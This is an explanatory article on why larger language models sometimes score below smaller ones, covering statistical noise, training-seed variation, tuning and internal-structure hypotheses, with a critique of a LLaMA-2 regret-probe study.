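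With no word limit, the small models scored 84.4 percent and the large ones 40.2. The limit raised the large models to 66.5 percent and lowered the small ones by only 3.1 points, which cut the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78. Allowing only the final answer narrowed the gap to 7.8 points, but both groups became less accurate, so some written reasoning was useful.

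| Benchmark | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, word limit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The experiment gives good evidence that a prompt can hide part of what a large model can do, but it probably overstates the size of the effect. Hakim chose the questions because large models had failed on them, and chose the large models partly because they tended to write too much. Two of these four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's own threshold for a large model. The two negative figures in the table, where large models moved ahead, come from benchmarks that contributed only 13 and 11 questions.

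The effect of brevity on the other 1,370 questions, where the large models had not fallen behind, is also unclear. A word limit could lower their scores there, as it slightly widened the gap on BoolQ. Short replies are also easier for scoring software to read, so some of the gain may come from easier scoring rather than better answers.

Saxena and colleagues tried the opposite change by asking both models in each of their 375 cases to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, though 96 cases remained and 101 reversed. The lead would probably have shrunk somewhat in any retest, because the team had selected cases where it was large. The gap also narrowed partly because the small models became less accurate, as they did in 251 of the cases. Neither longer nor shorter answers favour large models in general, and a comparison under one prompt can give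 the wrong impression of how well both sizes perform.

### Sparse models and uneven recipes

Some of the vision-language reversals may come from ranking mixture-of-experts models by total parameters. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It scored 62.4 percent on BLINK, a test of visual perception, while the dense 4-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 66.4 percent.

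Sparse architecture explains only a small part of the vision-language results. In the two families that include sparse models, the larger model scored worse in 3.7 percent of comparisons involving at least one sparse model and in 3.2 percent of comparisons between dense models. The dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 22 points lower than the 4-billion one on jigsaw questions. Gemma 3 has no sparse models, yet its 4-billion version scored 39 points higher than its 27-billion one on 71 economics questions.

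Differences in training may account for many of the remaining cases. Models of different sizes in one of these families can also differ in their image encoder, training data, fine-tuning and the language model they start from. Saxena and colleagues therefore don't attribute the reversals to parameter count, and suggest training several sizes with the same published recipe to isolate its effect.

The effect of a recipe is easier to see when size stays the same. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested small models on 60 diagnostic tasks from IT operations, such as finding the service behind an unexpected cloud bill, in which they had to call software tools to gather evidence. Phi 3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored close to zero, while the newer Phi-4 Mini, of the same size, reached 28.6 percent. Across the Phi family, nearly half the failures on cost tasks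 involved both a tool error and running out of steps. A very low score on a test like this may therefore reflect trouble operating the tools more than trouble diagnosing the fault.

The same study found that scores did not rise steadily with size in any of its three model families, even when averaged over three runs per model. Among Qwen's coding models, the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored 33.9 percent. Every model received the same prompts with no individual tuning, which keeps the comparison simple, but the prompts may suit some models better than others.

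### Double descent

In all these examples, a task score gets worse while the loss may still be improving. In double descent, the loss itself, or the error rate on new data, falls as models grow, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak appears near the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. A model of that size has very few ways to fit the data, so fitting every mislabelled example makes its predictions erratic between the training examples. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 with image classifiers and small translation models, most clearly when some training labels were wrong.

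Current pretraining rarely meets these conditions. Developers train on trillions of tokens and use most of them only once or a few times, so the model never comes close to fitting all the text exactly. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, even counting the parameters in its lookup tables. Measured losses also fall smoothly with scale. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from a power law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

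Heavy repetition of training data is the main exception. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times, and a model with 800 million parameters performed like one with 400 million. Developers who run short of new text could approach these conditions, as could anyone who fine-tunes a large model on a small dataset. But double descent in pretraining doesn't explain a larger model's lower score on a task if the model still has a lower loss than the smaller one on text it wasn't trained on.

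### Single tasks, averages and large size gaps

In the Qwen3-VL results, whether a larger model scores worse than a smaller one depends heavily on whether a forecaster compares them on a single category or a whole benchmark. Jigsaw is one of the 14 categories in BLINK, and MMMU is a test of university-level subjects. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Jigsaw | BLINK, all categories | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
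| 2B | 64.7 | 54.7 | 41.6 |
| 4B | 84.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 |
| 8B | 71.3 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 60.0 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| 32B | 62.0 | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| 235B-A22B | 70.7 | 68.8 | 64.2 |

The jigsaw curve is irregular, with a peak at 4 billion parameters that no larger model matches. The BLINK average has a shallower dip, and the MMMU score rises with each increase in model size. Of the 171 combinations of family and category in this study with at least one reversal, 87 percent were similarly irregular, with scores that moved both up and down instead of declining steadily.

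Small reversals are common in single categories, where the larger model scored higher in 74.8 percent of all comparisons and tied or fell behind in the rest. Reversals in whole-benchmark averages are much rarer. Across all pairs of sizes within each family on the nine test sets, the larger model had the lower average in 12 of 423 comparisons, or 2.8 percent. Between neighbouring sizes, the average fell in 9 of 135 steps, and four of those drops were half a point or less. Averages reverse less often because many unrelated gains and losses cancel out. For the same reason, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's average result on most groups of short programming problems, although performance on an individual problem sometimes worsened with scale.

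Reversals still occur when one model is moderately larger than the other. When Saxena and colleagues kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice the total parameters, 3.3 percent of comparisons still met their five-question threshold. When they compared the smallest and largest models in each of the three families with more than two sizes, they found reversals in 9 of 666 single-category comparisons (1.4 percent) and in none of the 27 benchmark averages. Those were ordinary tests. On tasks designed to exploit a model's habits, even a very large increase in size doesn't guarantee a better score, as PaLM's results on 8 of the 11 prize tasks show.

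## How can one tell a real dip from noise or an unfair comparison?

If three models of different sizes are equally good, their scores are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, ignoring ties. Only one of these orders rises with size, and in two of them the middle-sized model scores lowest. A dip at the middle size therefore appears one time in three even when size makes no difference.

Size usually makes some difference, so suppose that each step up in size truly adds 1 point and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A model that gets half its answers right has a standard error of 1.5 points on a test of about 1,100 questions. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the difference between two scores has a standard error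 of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 points. The true gain of 1 point is 0.47 of that, so noise will make the larger model score lower about 32 percent of the time.

Three model sizes give two steps, and at least one step reverses about 60 percent of the time. The figure would be 54 percent if the steps were independent, but they share the middle model. When that model's score is low by chance, the first step reverses and the second looks larger than it is. Both steps therefore seldom reverse together, which raises the chance that at least one does.

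| True gain per step | One given step reverses | At least one of two reverses | Middle model comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 83% | 33% |
| 1 point | 32% | 60% | 28% |
| 2 points | 17% | 34% | 17% |
| 3 points | 8% | 16% | 8% |

With a true gain of 1 point per step, the middle model scores lowest almost as often as it would with no gain, so a dip of this kind is very weak evidence about whether larger models are better.

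### Comparing answers question by question

The models in a comparison usually answer the same questions, so their errors aren't independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by counting only the questions that exactly one model got right. If the smaller model alone solved b questions and the larger alone solved c, out of n, then

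difference = (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n

Suppose two models each answer half of 1,100 questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 550 questions. If that happens on only 220, the standard error of the difference between their scores falls from 2.12 points to 1.35. The chance of a given step reversing then falls from 32 to 23 percent, and the chance of at least one reversal in two steps falls from 60 to about 45 percent.

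The same formula can show that a dip is too lopsided to be noise. The vision-language study's jigsaw result split 45 questions to 9, a gap of nearly five standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a million comparisons.

Some of the noise comes from the answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from that due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers to each problem lowers it to 1 or 2 points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so a 5-point dip on HumanEval could be significant with pairing and averaging but not with pairing alone.

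Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the true standard error in the example were 3 points instead of 1.5, a given step would reverse 41 percent of the time. A common mistake is to count related questions, such as several about the same passage, as independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that treat such questions as a cluster.

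Forecasters also tend to notice a dip after looking through many scores. Six models make 15 pairs. If the models were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would give at least one "significant" difference 54 percent of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only with both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. In one public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

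Even with these methods, very small differences are hard to detect. An evaluator would need about 39,000 questions for each model, without pairing, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point. With pairing, the number is still about 16,000 if the two models' results differ on a fifth of the questions. Few benchmarks are that long, so an evaluator usually can't tell whether a 1-point dip on a single test is real.

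### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one particular model is better than another, but not that size is the reason. If the developers trained both sizes again with new seeds, the scores would change, and adding test questions can't remove that variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance of a reversed step in the paired example rises from 23 back to 30 percent.

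*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation using ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same hyperparameters and 300-billion-token dataset, but each had different initial weights and saw the text in a different order. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, and larger models did better on tasks that any of them could do. On four harder tests, including the harder set of ARC science questions, every size scored close to chance. The ranking of sizes on such a test is nearly random, and only one of the 120 possible rankings of five sizes has scores that rise steadily with size.

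Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were 410-million-parameter models, the largest size, whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped. Because two of the ten runs at that size were bad, someone who had trained each size once would have had a one in five chance of getting a bad run there, and might have concluded that scaling had stopped working. With only ten runs, the true rate of bad runs could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

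Runs with similar average scores also gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer on about 62 percent of questions. A dip on a few questions is therefore much more likely to depend on the seed than a dip in a broad average.

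Studies differ on how much the random seed changes loss. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) reports changes of up to about 4 percent. At a loss of 2.0 that is 0.08, more than twice the predicted gap between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But 4 percent is a maximum, and the restarts the paper cites include BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 0.02 is probably closer to what is typical for small models, though an occasional bad run does much worse.

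### Runs that either succeed or fail

A standard deviation is a poor summary when training runs fall into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups by training the same model many times.

| Task | What it tests | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 |
| Addition | Sums of length 40 after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 |
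| Grammar | Turning statements into questions | 80 |
| MMLU | Relearning multiple-choice answers after partial resetting | 80 (20 for the larger model, according to an appendix) |

On the addition task, the smallest models all failed on the longer sums. At somewhat larger sizes, some runs failed and others succeeded, with few scores in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped abruptly once successes outnumbered failures. A developer who trained each size once would probably have seen a similar jump.

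The same process can produce a dip. Suppose that successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 10, and that the chance of success is 50 percent for a small model and 70 percent for a larger one. The expected score rises from 50 to 66. But with one run of each, there is a 15 percent chance that the small model succeeds and the large one fails, which gives an apparent fall of 80 points, and a 35 percent chance of the reverse, which gives an 80-point jump. Either result would be highly significant in a paired test, which would correctly show that these two models differ.

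The grammar task gives a real example. To turn "The dog that can't bark will run" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the main verb's auxiliary. A model can learn to move the first auxiliary, "can't", because both rules fit every question in its training data. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on sentences where the rules differ. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they always applied the wrong rule. A developer who trained only one model of each depth could, by chance, have seen the score fall from 70 percent to 0.

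On the counting task, the dip remained after averaging over all 250 runs. When the researchers widened four-layer models, the mean score fell and then rose. The mean among successful runs kept rising, so the fall came from more runs failing at intermediate widths, which was a real effect of size. Running more seeds can therefore confirm a dip as well as rule one out, and can show whether the ability got weaker or training became less likely to produce it.

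In the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU examples. When those examples made up 10 percent of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near 0 percent because it had failed to learn the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around or above the guessing level. The smaller model's two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the training loss across runs had only one peak, so a developer watching only the training loss would have had little warning of a failure.

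These experiments show that two-peaked scores can occur, but not how often they do in full-size models. The synthetic tasks are narrow, and resetting part of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training a new one. A large model trained on trillions of tokens also has many more chances to learn a format or a rule.

### Unequal tuning

One model size can also fall below the trend because its developers chose poor hyperparameters for it. Lourie and colleagues randomly sampled combinations of learning rate, batch size and five other settings, and needed 256 combinations per model size to get an accurate scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted larger models poorly.

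Small models need so many tries because few of their combinations come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share is 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. With 16 tries, the chances rise to 73 percent for the smaller model and over 99 percent for the larger.

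By this arithmetic, giving every size the same small number of tries handicaps the small models most, which usually makes the benefit of size look too large. Tuning can produce a dip only if it hurts the larger model more, for example when that model uses a learning rate carried over from a smaller one that doesn't suit the larger size. Fahim and Karim's deepest models may have had this problem.

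An equal number of tries can also be unfair to a design that is harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. They gave the older position about 512 combinations of settings at the two smallest sizes and the newer one 128. Even so, many runs with the older position clustered at a worse loss. When the results were extrapolated, the older position eventually came out ahead if the fit gave each design its own loss floor, but the newer one stayed ahead if the two shared a floor.

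These numbers do not apply directly to large released models. The biggest model in the experiment had 268 million parameters, and the learning rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, whereas experienced developers start from settings known to work. Both differences suggest that tuning matters less for released models. At four characters per token, however, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 in loss per token, eight times the predicted gap between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A large model could therefore easily be in the "good" region and still do worse than the next smaller model. Developers of very large models can rarely afford a second full run if the first goes badly. The experiment also covered only pretraining, while many released models go through several further stages, each with its own settings.

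### Checks, from cheap to expensive

A forecaster who finds a dip should start with the cheap explanations, since they need no new training.

| Check | What it can rule out | What could still explain the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the test, paired, with several answers per question and some new questions | Sampling noise and a lucky choice of questions | The prompt, the scoring, or a real difference between these models |
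| 2. Change the prompt and the metric | Format errors, cut-off answers and scoring faults | Different training at different sizes |
| 3. Compare the training recipes | Unequal data, tuning, fine-tuning or active parameters | An unlucky training run |
| 4. Train the same sizes with new seeds | A failed or unusual run | A fault in the shared recipe, or an effect of size |
| 5. Train intermediate sizes | A problem confined to one size | Something peculiar to this family |
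| 6. Test another family | A quirk of one developer's data or methods | A tendency of this task across current models |

New questions matter in the first check because the dip was singled out partly from results on the original ones. An unusually large gap is likely to be partly luck, and reusing the same questions would keep that luck in the result.

In the second check, a score far below the guessing level is a useful sign. A model that gets 3 percent on four-option questions may be failing to give its answers in the expected form, as the failed MMLU runs did, or it may be choosing tempting wrong answers, as models did on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Someone has to read the answers to tell which. The metric can also matter, because all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a small change.

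The third check should include each model's loss on the same unseen text, measured per character if the tokenizers differ. If the larger model also has a higher loss, its training probably went wrong or used less suitable data. If its loss is lower and only the task score fell, a general training failure is less likely. An unlucky run is still possible, since the failures on MMLU in Zhao and colleagues' experiment didn't show up in the training loss.

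The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the dip. If scores vary between runs by 1 point, detecting a true 1-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 16 runs of each size, even with a perfectly accurate test. A 5-point dip would stand out from that variation with a single run of each size. It would not stand out on the addition task, where runs fall into two groups and a failed run can score far more than 5 points lower. In that case, at least two or three more runs at the size that dipped are sensible.

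Choshen and colleagues recommend using compute to train more sizes instead of repeating seeds, and they consider five models a safe number for fitting a scaling law. This is good advice for estimating a whole curve, because one odd model matters less among many. For explaining a single dip, repeated seeds at the same size should come first, since a new size changes both the seed and the parameter count. Intermediate sizes become more useful once the dip has persisted across seeds. If all the models are equally good, chance puts the middle of three sizes last a third of the time, but it puts the middle three of five sizes below both ends only a tenth of the time.

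Outsiders can do the first two checks and the last on any model they can run. They can do only part of the third, because many developers don't publish their training data or settings. The fourth and fifth require training, which is affordable mainly for small models. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million. Small runs can't test a dip that appears only in much larger models, so for the largest systems, comparison with another model family is often the only substitute for a second run. That comparison is weaker evidence if both developers used the same web text, or if one trained its model on the other's outputs, because the two families may share the same fault.

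## Does internal organisation explain dips that size cannot?

If a dip persists through all these checks, its cause may lie inside the model. Training produces specialised groups of neurons and attention heads that no designer specified, and these may work together better in one model than in another of similar size. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an explanation for a dip in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. It suggests that performance depends on both parameter count and "architectural integration maturity", and that complex abilities may appear only when a model has enough of both. The second factor refers to the model's internal organisation, not the architecture that Meta's designers chose.

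### The regret experiment

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information they contain. If a probe can tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, for example, the hidden states contain information about tense.

Cui and colleagues built a probe for regret, which they defined as a model's admission that an earlier answer was wrong. They gave each model 1,356 questions along with fabricated evidence for a wrong answer. They then asked the model whether it regretted its answer, once after a vague hint and again after showing it the true evidence. The positive samples were hidden states at the word "regret" in the second and third answers, and the negative samples were hidden states at equivalent positions in the first answer.

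They also sorted the neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state, into three groups. Regret neurons were relatively more active on positive samples, non-regret neurons were relatively more active on negative ones, and dual neurons showed little difference. To measure the link between two groups, they calculated mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one group's average activation from the other's. On their scale, 0 means the groups are unrelated.

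| Final layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 98.2% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Specificity (negative samples labelled correctly) | 97.2% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Sensitivity (positive samples labelled correctly) | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information, regret and dual | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| Mutual information, regret and non-regret | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Mutual information, non-regret and dual | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

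The accuracy figures come from a robustness test in which the team disabled randomly chosen neurons. The 13B model's lower accuracy is due entirely to false alarms, since its probe found every positive sample.

### Why the dip doesn't support the hypothesis

The 13B model has more parameters than the 7B model and more mutual information between regret and dual neurons, the pair that Cui and colleagues emphasise. It should score higher on both counts, but it scored lower. The team suggests that a value of 0.024 may mark a transition phase, but they don't explain why partial integration would be worse than almost none. Their proposed threshold of 0.071 is simply the value they measured in the 70B model.

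Other measures do change direction at 13B. Mutual information between regret and non-regret neurons peaks there. Disabling the regret and dual neurons together also had much less effect at 13B, where accuracy fell to 90.3 percent, than at 7B (57.7 percent) or 70B (49.3 percent). This could be a sign of weaker integration at 13B, although the mutual information for the same pair suggests the opposite. With only three models, the middle-sized one will have the highest or lowest value on any measure two times in three by chance. Cui and colleagues report mutual information and a joint-removal coefficient for each of the three pairs of neuron groups. Two of these six measures change direction at 13B, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

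The groups are not comparable between models either. The team set each group's cut-off at a multiple of the standard deviation of the neurons' scores, using 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 for the three models. The dual group contains 51, 65 and 90 percent of the neurons, respectively. If the scores followed a bell curve, such narrow bands would contain only 2 to 4 percent. A few extreme scores probably inflated the standard deviation, because each score is an average of ratios whose denominators can be close to zero. The rise in mutual information may partly reflect these changes in group size.

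The probe may also be detecting the word "regret" instead of a state of regret. Every positive sample is the token "regret", and the negative samples come from answers where the model expressed no regret. The procedure, as described, does not exclude replies such as "I do not regret my answer". In the 70B model, the probe reached 99.5 percent at the sixth of 80 layers, which is unsurprising if the task is to recognise a word. A better control would use negative samples that also contain "regret" but admit no error.

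Even a perfect probe measures what a model represents, which may differ from what it does. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that models' answers about a text's authorship often contradicted the information in their hidden states, and links the decline in those answers to post-training. Cui and colleagues' interventions have the same limitation, since they disabled neurons and recorded the probe's accuracy but not whether the model still expressed regret in its replies.

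The dip may be noise. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but if each question supplied one positive and one negative sample, the set would contain about 800 samples. The accuracy gap between 7B and 13B would then be about 1.2 standard errors and the specificity gap just under 2, or roughly 13 false alarms against 22. If most questions supplied twice as many samples, the gaps would be about 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors, but samples from the same question aren't independent. Cui and colleagues ran each experiment five times and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points. They didn't retrain LLaMA-2 for those runs, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much a new training seed would change the result.

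Several other things changed along with model size. Each model wrote its own answers, so the text behind the samples differed. The class balance also differed, with positive samples making up about 42 percent of the test set for 7B, 48 percent for 13B and 51 percent for 70B. These shares can be inferred from the probe's accuracy in tests where disabling neurons made it give every sample the same label. Equalising them would not remove the dip. The probe also grew from about 17 million weights for 7B to 67 million for 70B. The 70B model reportedly uses grouped-query attention while the smaller two do not, which could affect the rise from 13B to 70B but not the dip between 7B and 13B.

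Cui and colleagues call the dip a preliminary observation from only three model sizes and say that the two-factor hypothesis needs validation. They don't count the dip or the hypothesis among the paper's main contributions. They recommend testing models that are more closely spaced in size and trained with identical objectives.

### Induction heads

Better evidence that internal structure affects ability comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose "Anna Kowalski" appears in a text and "Anna" appears later. An induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Anna" and raises the probability of "Kowalski". This normally takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head then attends to the token marked "Anna".

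*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that followed these heads through training. The heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the training loss showed a small bump and the models became much better at in-context learning, which is the use of information in the prompt. Disabling the heads in a finished model shows only that the model now depends on them. To test whether in-context learning depended on the circuit, Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the attention calculation so that the circuit could form within a single layer.

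Although induction heads matter for ability, they are a poor candidate for explaining dips between sizes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the point at which they form depends on the batch size B (the number of texts in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text):

tokens at formation ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

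Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size did not significantly improve the predictions. Induction heads should form after about 820 million tokens at any of these sizes when each batch contains 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. A developer who trains on 2 trillion tokens passes that point in the first 0.05 percent of the run, so two finished models are unlikely to differ in whether they have induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found a non-monotonic relation between the formation point and the final loss, so earlier formation is not always better.

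Other heads develop more slowly and might still differ between finished models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates, in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and soon levelled off, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening to the end. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise when induction heads appeared but kept rising long after they levelled off, so induction heads can't account for the whole gain.

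### The quanta model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how a smooth scaling law could arise from many abrupt changes like this one. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of quanta, separate facts or skills that a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the k-th most useful one helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1). After a network has learned n quanta, its loss is

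L_n = L_∞ + constant × n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss that would remain after learning them all. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, which gives the size term of a scaling law.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of different frequencies. Networks learned each subtask suddenly once they were large enough, but the average loss fell smoothly. Real language models showed this pattern less clearly. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, a few tokens became predictable abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived similar quanta from a mathematical model of how data forms clusters. In that theory, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so even a skill that depends on only one quantum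 may improve smoothly.

In the idealised quanta model, a larger network learns everything a smaller one does and more, so no skill ever gets worse. A dip becomes possible if training sometimes skips a quantum. Michaud and colleagues saw noisier results when they varied network size than when they varied the data, and suggested that the initial weights influence which quanta a network learns.

Missing the rarest of n learned quanta raises the reducible loss by a fraction of about α/n. For the Pythia models α was about 0.083, so with 10,000 quanta the increase would be less than 0.001 percent. The model could still fail a test of that one skill that a smaller model passed. The theory therefore allows a dip in one skill with almost no change in loss, but chance in training would cause it, not immature integration. Retraining a model of the same size with new seeds would usually remove the dip.

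### Superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a toy model to study how interference between features that share directions affects the loss. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most frequent features, without overlap, and the loss depends on how common the ignored features are. When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature but all of them overlap, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to width. Random directions in an m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

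Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in four families of open models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted width exponent as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. It cautions that these measurements concern the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Superposition helps explain the form of the size penalty, but it mainly predicts another smooth curve and gives no reason to expect a dip. LLaMA-2's width, for example, rises from 4,096 at 7B to 5,120 at 13B, which should reduce the interference by about 20 percent.

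### Does internal structure predict anything that loss doesn't?

Controlled comparisons suggest that models with equal loss and the same training data usually get similar scores. If so, internal organisation can have little effect on broad averages, though it can have more on narrow tests. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, networks of the same size learned different rules from the same examples. The networks differed internally in a way that affected their behaviour, but the researchers found this by testing that behaviour, not by measuring the networks' structure in advance.

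Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each model's output responded to small changes in its input. Among models with the same number of parameters, from 10 million upwards, those with a weaker response had lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. The measure may help explain why one shape does better than another. But among the best shapes at each of twelve sizes, it explained only 93.7 percent of the variation in loss, while parameter count explained 98.8 percent.

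*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closer to predicting abilities. This 2026 study predicted how accuracy on each of 26 composite tasks would develop during training, using the other tasks' learning curves and the similarity between the tasks' internal representations. The predictions explained 67 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. However, accuracy on most tasks rises as loss falls during training, so a forecast based on loss alone might explain much of the same variation. The method also predicts progress within a single training run, not differences between finished models of different sizes.

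*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured the structure of hidden states in 25 models that differed only in their random seed, and found that it correlated with how well each model did on other tasks after fine-tuning. Size, data and training objective can't explain these differences in performance, but loss might, because it also varies between seeds. If structure still predicted performance after adjusting for each model's loss, that would provide the evidence the two-factor hypothesis lacks.

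### What a convincing test would need

Before seeing any scores, researchers would have to define the measure of integration completely, including the layer, the groups of neurons and the cut-offs. They should also specify how they expect integration to affect performance. If they expect an effect only past a threshold, they should set that threshold on one set of models and keep it for the next.

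The test would then need many sizes and several seeds at each size, all with the same recipe. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between structure and score among models of one size requires about 30 runs. The PolyPythias suite has ten runs per size, which could reliably detect only correlations near 0.8, although pooling its five sizes would help. The researchers would fit one formula using loss and parameter count and another that adds the internal measure, then compare the two on sizes and model families not used for fitting. Forecasts should include the internal measure only if it reduces the error on those unseen models.

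A successful prediction would not establish the cause, because good training could produce both better scores and a tidier internal structure. To test the cause, researchers would have to change the structure while keeping size, data and compute the same, as Olsson and colleagues did when they made it easier for induction heads to form. For the regret hypothesis, they would need to train several 13B models to have stronger links between the two groups of neurons, then check whether these models admit errors in their replies more reliably than ordinary 13B models.

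## Can small models predict when a specific ability will appear?

Measures of internal structure can't yet forecast abilities, so forecasters have to work from the scores and losses of smaller models. Forecasting is hardest when every model so far does no better than guessing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

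The scale at which an ability appears differs between model families. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance only at 175 billion parameters, while Chinchilla did so at 70 billion.

When scores stay near chance as models grow, people can misjudge the cause. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

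### How much of the jump comes from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. An exact-match test gives credit only if all 10 are right, so the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

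| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

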